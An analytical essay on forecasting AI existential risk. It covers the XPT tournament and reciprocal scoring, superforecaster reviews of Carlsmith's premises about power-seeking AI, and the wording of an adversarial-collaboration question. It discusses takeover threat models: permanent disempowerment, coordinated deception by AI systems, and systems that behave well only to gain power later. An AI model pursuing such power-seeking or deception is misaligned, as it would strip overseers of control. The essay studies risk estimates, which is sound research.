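For near-term questions, the institute could pay forecasters for accuracy in the usual way. It held part of its grant in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and used a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. This approach fails for questions about 2100 because few people will work harder for a small payment at the end of the century.

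Karger and colleagues had already proposed a way around this, known as reciprocal scoring. In the XPT it worked as follows:

1. A forecaster gave her own probability. No money depended on it.
2. She predicted what the superforecasters would answer and what the experts would answer, without seeing either group's forecasts.
3. The organisers compared her predictions with what the two groups had in fact answered.
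4. The closer she came, the better her score.

Suppose Ana believes that AI has a 6% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and she guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 1% and the AI experts' median 5%. Ben believes the chance is 0.1% and guesses medians of 0.5% and 3.5%. The real medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Ana missed by 0.62 and 2 percentage points and Ben by 0.12 and 0.5. Ben scores better and is paid more. In effect, the other participants' opinions resolve the question, so his score doesn't depend on his own belief or on whether AI causes extinction.

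The method assumes that the target group judges well. If it does, the best guess about the group's answer will be close to the best guess about the truth, and a forecaster who wants the prize has to weigh the evidence much as the group would. Karger's team tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions that resolved. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned more for being close to the truth, and a third earned more for being close to what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

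The results therefore depend on the group whose forecasts are being predicted. Karger gave the example of predicting what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject, where your best answer might be 50%, whatever you believed yourself. A group of experts can fail in a less obvious way, by sharing a mistake. Someone in 2022 who had good evidence that AI was about to advance quickly, but knew that most superforecasters would dismiss it as hype, would have earned more by predicting the dismissal.

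The results show hints of this weakness. The fifth of the superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. The best fifth of the AI experts put it at 0.24%, far below the 3% given by AI experts as a whole. These figures may not show that better judges see less risk, because the best fifth of the experts was only five people, and Hadshar reports that the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may simply know how the others think.

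*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, adds that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is a real error, but it concerns other people's views rather than AI. Some of the penalty may also come from how the score is calculated. If the score counts gaps in percentage points, someone at 20% who assumes that others think the same will miss the superforecasters' median by almost 20 points, while someone at 0.001% who assumes this will miss it by less than half a point.

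Hadshar lists the incentives among the reasons to take the XPT more seriously than an ordinary survey. That reason holds for participants' guesses about other people, but the headline medians are mostly participants' own beliefs, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Participants earned nothing for those beliefs, so in this respect the medians resemble earlier surveys.

### What the medians show

| AI question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters | Gap in percentage points |
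|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

The two groups' forecasts are furthest apart for 2030 and closest for 2100 when compared as ratios, but the order reverses when they are compared in percentage points. Karger thinks the choice of measure depends on the use. In a calculation that multiplies a probability by a loss, an eightfold difference in the probability makes an eightfold difference in the result. For a government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, the important difference is that 12% exceeds that limit and 2.13% does not.

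The large ratios for 2030 also have little practical meaning, because no result would let us tell the two groups apart. If humanity survives to 2030, a forecast of 0.02% will have a Brier score of 0.00000004 and a forecast of 0.0001% will have an even smaller one, a difference that would change a forecaster's bonus by less than a cent.

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. It is 3 / 12, or 25%, for the experts and 0.38 / 2.13, or about 18%, for the superforecasters. Of the 7.9-fold difference over extinction, a factor of 5.6 comes from disagreement about whether a catastrophe will happen and only a factor of 1.4 from disagreement about how it would end. The superforecasters' arguments about remote villages and the Sahara apparently were not the main source of their disagreement with the experts.

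The 25% is also hard to reconcile with the 30% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave in September 2025 to a 95% fall in population after an AI catastrophe, because the XPT's version required fewer than 5,000 survivors. The groups and years differ, but one would expect the more extreme event to get a much lower probability. Many forecasters may be imagining a single outcome in which nearly everyone dies, and giving it about the same probability wherever the threshold is set.

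In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median among 78 superforecasters was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given in the tournament for extinction by AI without that assumption. For the AI experts it was 6%, compared with 2%. She concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of the risk.

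But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asks about human extinction and does not name AI as the cause. Superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from any cause at 1%, and experts in all fields at 6%, without assuming that AGI would arrive. On a literal reading, AGI made no difference to the risk. Most respondents had just spent months on AI extinction and probably read the question as Hadshar did, as asking about extinction caused by AI, but that reading also has a problem. If the risk is 1% given AGI by 2070 and 0.225% overall, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5%, but the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, which the tournament defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. Medians don't have to obey the rules of probability, and the survey defined AGI differently, as AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour fully or to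 transform the world as profoundly, but the numbers still cannot all describe one consistent view.

The experts' forecasts also depended on how the survey defined AI. When it replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. The superforecasters' median stayed at 1%.

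### Takeover without mass death

Like the Ragnarök questions, the XPT's two AI questions leave out a future in which AI systems take permanent control and most people survive. Karger spoke of splitting "existential catastrophe" into two types, extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and any permanent loss of control that ruins the future. It would not normally include the death of 10% of humanity. The XPT's extinction question is therefore narrower than Ord's definition, and its 10% question falls mostly outside it.

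The organisers have said little publicly about why they asked about extinction and catastrophe rather than disempowerment. A reader of Hadshar's post asked whether the first two had just been easier to operationalise. The person who replied for the institute had not been there when the questions were set, but guessed that this was right. The guess is sensible, because deaths leave records that people on opposite sides of the AI debate could accept, while disempowerment does not. Requiring disempowerment to be "permanent" makes the question harder still to resolve, because a resolver in 2100 could not know whether humans might regain control in 2150.

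The same reader's supposition that a forecast of existential risk would have fallen between the forecasts for extinction and catastrophe holds only if nearly every takeover would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who expects AI systems to gain control through money, persuasion and dependence could consistently rate disempowerment as more likely than mass death. Another reader wanted a question on loss of control for a different reason. He argued that nobody can foresee much of what happens after humans lose control, so the loss itself is more useful to forecast. The institute did ask about a wider set of outcomes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

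The main tournament also left out engineered pathogens because the institute's funders were concerned about dangerous information. Participants forecast those risks only once, in the survey afterwards. Any team that thought AI would be most dangerous as a designer of diseases had to include that judgement in its answers to the AI questions.

### Carlsmith's 14% in the wrong row

Hadshar put the XPT medians in a table beside other people's earlier forecasts. The row for AI catastrophe lists 2.13% for superforecasters, 12% for AI experts, and "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%". A reader comparing these figures will think that Carlsmith and the AI experts roughly agree, and that the superforecasters are six times less worried than he was.

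The 14% is the product of his first four premises, and the fourth requires more than $1 trillion of damage but doesn't require any deaths. Hadshar gives the premises in a footnote and warns in another note that the forecasts may differ in definition and date, but the table shows only the number. Its other two entries, from Metaculus and the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, fit the row better.

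| Forecast | What has to happen | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Metaculus | An AI failure reduces the population by more than 10% | 2100 | 3.99% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI kills a billion people | 2100 | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage | 2070 | about 14% |

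Anyone who gives a 12% chance to AI killing 800 million people must give at least a 12% chance to AI causing a trillion dollars of damage, and would probably give a much higher one. A superforecaster who gives those deaths a 2.13% chance could consistently accept Carlsmith's 14% for the damage. So we can't tell from this row whether either group agreed with him.

Even the Metaculus figure is not quite comparable to the XPT's, because Metaculus measures the fall in population and the XPT measures deaths. Births now exceed deaths by roughly 70 million a year, or 350 million over five years. If that continued, AI would have to kill about 1.15 billion people to reduce the population by a tenth, but just over 800 million to meet the XPT's threshold. In a real disaster, births would also fall sharply, which would narrow the difference.

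The extinction row has the same problem. It lists Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10% beside the XPT's 0.38% and 3%, but Carlsmith's figure is for an existential catastrophe by 2070 and Ord's is for one by 2120. Neither estimate requires the population to fall below 5,000, or to fall at all.

### What participants complained about

The most common complaint was that there was too much to do. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote that the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and that the debates, which lasted almost three months, produced very little after the first couple of weeks. He would rather have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would move from human to superhuman ability. The risk questions were also repetitive by design. Each required forecasts for three dates, plus two guesses about other people's forecasts for each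 of 2050 and 2100, so the two AI questions alone required at least fourteen numbers.

Others complained about the quality of the debate. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said he spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wishing he could set up calls, because he had never known a written comment thread to change minds on anything so complicated. Elsewhere, participants described answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability of an event by 2030 than by 2050, and a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided it.

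Karger, who read along as an administrator, agreed that the quality varied. Some exchanges were excellent, but others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical failure, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would go no further. Karger still thinks participants engaged more deeply than in any earlier study of these risks. He says he would ask fewer questions next time.

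These complaints matter most for interpreting the lack of agreement. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, says the study's most puzzling scientific question is why people with a financial reason to persuade each other did not converge. The median expert forecast of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the median superforecaster forecast fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to about 8. But 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts left, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropout distorted the final figures much, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thinks those who left would not have either.

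The complaint most relevant to the wording concerns the notes attached to the questions. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. A participant whose own figure for AI extinction was 22% suspected that many people had taken Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar number as the most alarming view a reasonable person could hold, and had not wanted to go beyond it. The experts' first median of 6% fits this suspicion, but the superforecasters' 0.5% doesn't, unless they were better at resisting the same notes. An employee of the institute thought that most experts already had settled views, which would have made the notes less likely to influence them. A fair test would need a second group to answer the same questions without the list.

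Carlsmith may have influenced forecasters through his premises as well as his total. One participant recalled, without checking his notes, that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own probabilities. That chain ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070, which under Carlsmith's definition need not kill anyone. If so, those forecasters answered Carlsmith's question and submitted the result as their answer to the XPT's.

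## What did forecasters say about power-seeking AI, premise by premise?

Some XPT participants used Carlsmith's chain of premises to answer a question about human extinction. In September 2022, while that tournament was still running, Good Judgment had other superforecasters judge the chain itself. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid the company $231,000 for this review and for forecasts of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end humanity or permanently limit its future. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the exchange collapsed.

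### From 21 reviews to one set of medians

In the first round, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their probabilities independently. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and 17 let it publish their reviews. The company then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their forecasts. Others who had not written reviews also forecast there. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last update and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

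The form was nearly identical to one that Open Philanthropy used for a dozen invited reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers. Carlsmith collected their probabilities and main objections in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A copy of the reviewers' form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, describes the premises as "imprecisely operationalized claims" and requests only a loose sense of each reviewer's views. It specifies a year for the premises and a damage threshold for one of them, but no resolver, data source or rules for edge cases.

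The form's short names for Carlsmith's six premises are, in order, Timelines (APS systems become feasible), Incentives (to build them), Alignment Difficulty (safe versions are much harder to build), High-Impact Failures (the trillion dollars of damage), Disempowerment, and Catastrophe.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Invited reviewers | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
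|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1% |

The figures for the two groups are medians. Those for the invited reviewers leave out blank answers and the premises that one reviewer merged.

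The invited reviewers and the superforecasters answered almost identically worded questions. Their medians are close for the first three premises but differ widely for the last three. The wording alone can't explain that difference, so much of it must come from who answered. Open Philanthropy chose the invited reviewers, and many of them already worked on AI risk.

The superforecasters' medians also changed between the two dates, rising for the probability of dangerous systems and falling for the probability of disaster. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, which may explain the higher figure for Timelines. But new people had joined by May 2023, so the medians don't show how many of the original 21 changed their minds.

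### Where the 25-fold gap comes from

Multiplying the May 2023 medians gives 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.21%. Carlsmith's figures give 5.14%, about 24.6 times as much. Dividing each of his figures by the median for that premise gives a ratio, and the logarithms of these ratios add up to the logarithm of 24.6. Each premise's share of the gap is therefore the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 24.6.

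| Premise | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.69 | −12% |
| High-Impact Failures | 2.6 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4 | 27% |

The shares are negative for premises on which the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. The superforecasters' first three medians imply a 42% chance that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones will be much harder to build. Carlsmith's figures imply 21%.

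This largely offsets the superforecasters' lower figure for High-Impact Failures. Multiplying the first four premises gives 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith, so they roughly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree much more about the next premise, that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. Including it lowers the product to about 0.5% on the superforecasters' medians and 5.4% on Carlsmith's estimates.

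If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95% for Catastrophe and kept their other figures, their product would have been 0.5%, about a tenth of his. If they had instead used his 40% for Disempowerment, it would have been 1.7%, about a third of his.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith's was 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%.

### Would a trillion dollars of damage be a warning?

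Much of the reasoning behind the invited reviewers' low figures for the fourth and fifth premises concerns "warning shots", early failures that are serious enough to alert people but small enough to survive. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave High-Impact Failures 10%, expecting warning shots and corrective feedback to prevent them. The same reviewer suspected that developers may need better control over a system's decisions before they can make it more capable.

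Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Disempowerment 20%. He thought people could correct a failure fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expected power to be spread among many actors, who could rely on cybersecurity, control of computing hardware and help from other AI systems. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that disempowerment would be permanent, gave it 0.5%.

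Daniel Kokotajlo gave the two premises 90% and 95%. He saw many ways the world could fail to get a suitable warning shot and doubted that it would respond adequately if it got one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which a system could do enormous damage but people could still stop it.

This disagreement affects the fifth premise because that premise assumes a trillion dollars of damage has already happened. Without misreading the question, an optimist can treat the damage as a strong warning and lower the chance of disempowerment, while a pessimist can treat it as proof that the safeguards have failed and raise the chance.

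Forecasters also had to guess what sort of damage the fourth premise meant. In his answers to the form in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, listed a financial crash, a pandemic, a policy that slows growth, the end of a valuable company and a costly political conflict, among other possibilities. Some of these would be much more alarming than others to someone worried about permanent disempowerment. Garfinkel found the fourth and fifth premises hard to judge separately and would rather have skipped the fourth. Carlsmith agreed that it was ambiguous. He added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by running a successful economy of their own. The fourth premise would then be false, and so the full chain of premises would be too, even though humans had been displaced.

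The individual forecasts vary enough to suggest that people pictured different disasters. Expert 6 gave High-Impact Failures 2% and Disempowerment 50%, while Non-expert 3 gave them 60% and 1%. The products are 1% and 0.6%, so the two forecasters nearly agree about the final outcome but disagree enormously about the intermediate step. Across all 21 forecasters, answers on High-Impact Failures ran from 0.001% to 100%. The forecaster who answered 0.001% was certain of Alignment Difficulty, and so must have thought that people would hardly ever deploy the dangerous systems or would almost always contain them.

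"Disempowerment" was also vague. Garfinkel was confident that it covered killing everyone, or a government of machines that imprisons people and ignores their wishes. He was unsure about a world like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where computer emulations of human minds dominate the economy. Carlsmith replied that the first two scenarios were close to what he mainly had in mind, but that he would also count a future in which AI systems leave people unharmed but deprive them of resources and opportunities. He considered it an edge case if AI systems took over through trades that everyone agreed to.

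A strict reading of "disempowerment", on which AI must kill or imprison nearly everyone, would make the fifth premise less likely and the sixth more likely, since few people would deny that such an outcome is a catastrophe. A loose reading would do the opposite. The superforecasters' May 2023 medians are low on both premises, so a single shared reading of the word cannot explain them.

A low total can also come from doubt about an earlier premise. Garfinkel's total was 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' product, but he gave Disempowerment 30%. He doubted Alignment Difficulty instead, giving it 15%. He expected that if trainers consistently penalised violence and coercion, a system would learn to rate such actions badly even when it got other things wrong. He thought it an open question where AI that kills everyone falls between failures like plane crashes, which engineers must work hard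 to prevent, and failures like exploding trousers, which makers of ordinary trousers don't have to worry about.

Carlsmith liked the comparison but replied that he worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour from a system that behaves well only to gain power later. The superforecasters put this premise at 58%, closer to his estimate than to Garfinkel's. They and Garfinkel therefore reached nearly identical totals while holding opposite views about which premise is likely to fail.

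### A premise about values

Carlsmith regards the last premise as substantially a matter of ethics rather than empirical forecasting. The clairvoyant from the test for clear questions would know exactly what the machines had done and how every human lived afterwards, but she would still have to decide which futures are valuable. A resolver in 2070 therefore could not settle the premise either.

The individual forecasts for Catastrophe look like answers to an ethical question. In September 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave it 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. Only four fell in between, so few forecasts were near the median of 76.5%. Six of the ten AI experts were in the low group, and seven of the eleven non-experts were in the high one. This difference may arise because knowing more about AI changes how people imagine a world run by machines, since it should not change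 their values.

Two forecasters gave serious reasons for a low figure. Aschenbrenner, who gave 50%, thought that systems that escape correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, and that their values might even be better than ours. Garfinkel, at 75%, imagined a benign dictator who cares about human welfare and inequality but refuses to step down. He also pointed out that people might mistreat AI systems, or create ones that suffer, and that losing control by accident could then turn out better than keeping it.

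Some of the lowest answers may instead be estimates of how likely the catastrophe was to happen at all. One superforecaster gave 0.1%, which taken literally means near certainty that permanent disempowerment would *not* be a catastrophe. The published table of invited reviewers has a similar entry, far below 0.1%, with a note that the reviewer possibly misinterpreted the premise. If several people misread the premise this way, the 40% median mixes ethical judgements with forecasts of the whole chain of premises.

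### Two readings of strategic awareness

Strategic awareness, the third APS property, is open to interpretation because it requires only "reasonable accuracy" about the effects of gaining power. A lenient reader could apply this to a program that gives sensible answers to questions about coups, while a stricter reader could require a system that understands its own position and acts on that understanding. Two of the invited reviewers, Thorstad and Eli Lifland, asked Carlsmith to clarify the term.

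Expert 10 gave two forecasts for every question, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. These distorted the spreadsheet's median, so Carlsmith averaged them. The averages still limit how far apart the two answers could have been. The average for Timelines was 91.5%, and since neither answer can exceed 100%, both must be at least 83%. The average for High-Impact Failures was 0.054%, so neither answer can be above about 0.11%. The average for Alignment Difficulty was 49%, which could come from two answers of 49% or from 1% and 97%. The definition therefore made little difference to when this forecaster expected APS systems, but it may have greatly changed how hard they thought it would be to make those systems safe.

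Carlsmith also corrected the entries for Non-expert 8. The original data listed 0.01% for several questions, but the reviewer had written estimates such as "less than .5%" and, for Catastrophe, "<.5% or 5%".

### APS systems at 80%, AGI at 40%

In May 2023 the superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The same project's forecast was an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two 2070 forecasts are technically compatible because their thresholds differ, but wondered whether the differences justify so large a gap.

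The thresholds differ in at least two ways. An APS system has to beat the best humans at only *some* tasks that bring power, so a system that is brilliant at hacking but could not run a kitchen might qualify. The premise also requires only that people *could* build the system at an acceptable cost, whereas AGI has to exist. This second difference can explain only part of the gap, because the superforecasters expected strong incentives to build APS systems. Their medians imply a 72% chance that APS systems are affordable and that people have strong reasons to build them. Even if AGI exists only in such worlds, that leaves at least a 32% chance of reaching 2070 with affordable APS systems, strong incentives and no AGI. The superforecasters must have set a much higher bar for AGI than for APS systems, or else not kept closely to the definition when they answered the Timelines question.

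Good Judgment also asked forecasters whether, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 have gone extinct or had its future potential drastically curtailed because of loss of control of AGI. The median was 6%, six times the overall answer for the six premises. The two questions differ in almost every respect, so the gap doesn't show that the premises biased forecasters downwards.

| | The six premises | The separate question |
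|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1% | 6% |
| Kind of system | APS | AGI |
| Condition | None | AGI exists by 2070 |
| Deadline | 2070 | 2200 |
| Route | Misaligned power-seeking, with more than $1 trillion of damage on the way | Any loss of control of AGI |
| Outcome | Permanent disempowerment that counts as an existential catastrophe | Extinction, or a drastic loss of future potential |

Arithmetic can remove one of these differences. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives a 2.4% chance that both happen. That is still more than twice the 1%, and the remaining gap could come from the extra 130 years, the wider set of routes, the change of system, the simpler wording of the outcome, or some combination. To separate these effects, Good Judgment would have had to ask the same people several versions of the question, changing one feature at a time.

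### Does multiplying six premises push the total down?

Critics call the risk of error in such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so their objection is to how people estimate them.

One mistake is to forget that each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of ten heads in a row is one half, because after the first head the rest are certain. Someone who gives every toss 50% and multiplies gets about one in a thousand. In Carlsmith's chain, a world that has failed to make AI safe and then suffered a trillion dollars of damage is already handling the problem badly, so a forecaster should take that into account when estimating the later premises.

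People are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. If someone believes that each of six premises is 95% likely but writes 85% to avoid sounding overconfident, the product falls from 74% to 38%. Lifland thought that Carlsmith's framing encouraged this by drawing attention to whether a particular system will take over, when safety requires that *no* developer ever deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrained would be only 35%. Soares similarly argued that survival requires many things to go right.

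One reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that an estimate of 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen before 2070, when the disaster seemed to this reader to be what would happen without exciting surprises. Carlsmith adjusted for catastrophes that the premises leave out by only "a percentage point or two". The probabilities of Lifland's own premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%.

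Because of this objection, Good Judgment's form had a question that the other reviewers did not get. It explained the possible bias and asked whether the forecasters' multiplied total differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Comparing each superforecaster's overall figure with the product of his or her six premises gives a rough idea of the answer:

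- For 13 of the 21, the overall figure equals the product, give or take rounding.
- Four gave a higher overall figure, including Expert 10, whose averaged answers would not multiply neatly anyway.
- One gave a lower figure, 12% against a product of 16%.
- Three gave no single number. One of them wrote "20% or around 0%".

The 13 matches are weak evidence against the bias, since someone who has just filled in six probabilities may write down their product. Two of the higher answers suggest that the experts thought the product was too low. Expert 4 gave 5% overall with premises that multiply to 0.007%, and Expert 9 gave 15% with premises that multiply to 0.4%. But neither overall figure can be the chance that all six premises are true. Expert 9's first five premises multiply to 4%, and adding a sixth condition cannot raise that to 15%. These forecasters probably included catastrophes that happen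 in other ways, in which case they were answering a wider question.

The gap between the multiplied premises and the overall answer is a poor test of whether the chain biased any forecaster, because its direction depends on how the answers are spread across people. The gap between the superforecasters' 0.2% and 1% in May 2023 looks like the bias that critics predicted, but the September 2022 medians multiply to 0.9%, above the median overall answer of 0.3%. The invited reviewers' medians also multiply to 8.9%, above their median overall answer of 2.8%. This can happen because the median for each premise can come from a different person, and someone with a very low figure for one premise has a tiny total however high their other figures are.

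### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith said the project had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not moved him far towards the superforecasters. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how much to defer to the superforecasters' numbers without arguments that persuaded him, especially on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for the fact that he worries more about AI than many thoughtful people do. He was even less inclined to defer on the last premise, because he considered it a question of ethics.

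Carlsmith accepted that if high numbers from superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers had to make him less worried. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose he had thought it 80% likely that their numbers would be lower than his. A drop of one percentage point if they were lower would then have to balance a rise of four points if they were not, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. He had made no such forecast beforehand, but he thought he would have expected lower numbers, which justifies a small update.

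This reasoning is sound, but it makes the update depend on a guess about what he would have predicted, and it is easy to guess wrong in a convenient direction after the event. The case for deferring to the superforecasters also assumes they thought hard about the question. Carlsmith said they generally give lower numbers than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth, and cited the XPT as further evidence. A participant in that tournament replied that there had been barely any arguing in their subgroup. The 17 public reviews are better evidence of engagement, because each reviewer worked through the premises one at a time.

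Carlsmith also saw a problem with judging the superforecasters by their written arguments. He thought much of the disagreement was more about how much weight to give each consideration than about which considerations exist. Weighing may be what good forecasters do best, and they may not be able to explain it in writing. If so, he should have expected to find nothing new in their reviews whether they were right or wrong.

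## How did clauses about cause, collapse and humanity change what was forecast?

Good Judgment's superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about whether a disaster caused by AI would become permanent. In the spring of 2023, while the superforecasters were making their last update, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another group about permanent disaster, and this time the question defined almost every word. It was part of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to settle what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study and gives the full wording.

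### Twenty-two people chosen to disagree

The institute recruited eleven people it called sceptics and eleven it called concerned. The sceptics had all taken part in the XPT and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. The organisers expected each concerned participant to give an AI catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

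The work lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long run. In the published report, participants have first names as pseudonyms, beginning with A to K for sceptics and P to Z for the concerned.

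Everyone first answered the same main question, "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?", and could revise their answer later. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Recruitment created the gap between the groups, so the gap itself is less interesting than how little it changed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one participant said that failing to persuade superforecasters picked for their scepticism is very different evidence from failing to persuade a random group. One of the two sceptical experts replied that the long debate could still have raised the sceptics' forecasts by a few points, but it didn't. The reply has some force, because a sceptic at 0.1% had plenty of room to rise.

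### The wording of the question

The organisers attached four definitions to the main question:

- **Existential catastrophe.** Either humanity goes extinct or it suffers "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or that the human population stays below one million. Either state has to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break.
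- **Cause.** AI causes the catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe that it would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Half the panel works on global health and well-being, and half on long-run risks to humanity.
- **Human.** A human is a biological creature who passes any one of three tests: descent from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, the ability to have viable offspring with them, or recognition as *Homo* by at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022.
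- **Digital people.** If all humans choose to become digital entities, no catastrophe has happened, even though biological humans no longer exist. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers rules on borderline cases.

The clairvoyant could answer this question, because she would know even what the panels would think. Nobody else could confirm a collapse until a million years had passed, so the forecasts would never be scored. The institute paid participants for their time, not for the accuracy of their forecasts about 2100.

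### A trillion dollars for a million years

World output was about $100 trillion in 2022, so a collapse means losing about 99% of it. The population condition adds little to the GDP condition, because a million people would have to produce $1 million each per year to reach $1 trillion. A population small enough to meet the population condition will almost always meet the GDP condition too, unless it is extraordinarily rich.

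The GDP condition weakens an argument that many sceptics relied on, that people in remote places could survive. Ike pointed out that more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea live at a subsistence level. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 that people can reach only by air or sea. Such places are evidence against extinction, as the Sahara was in the XPT's debates. But on a call with the sceptic Blake, Wesley, from the concerned group, noticed that hunter-gatherers surviving in Papua New Guinea could plausibly meet the GDP condition even if there were more than a million of them.

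Blake answered that the survivors would have to stay that way for a million years, more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. In that time, they will almost certainly either die out or rebuild. If in each century they have a 1% chance of dying out and a 4% chance of rebuilding an economy larger than $1 trillion, the chance that they die out first is about 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Whether a collapse counts therefore depends mostly on how well small, poor populations recover, and knowledge of AI does little to help predict that.

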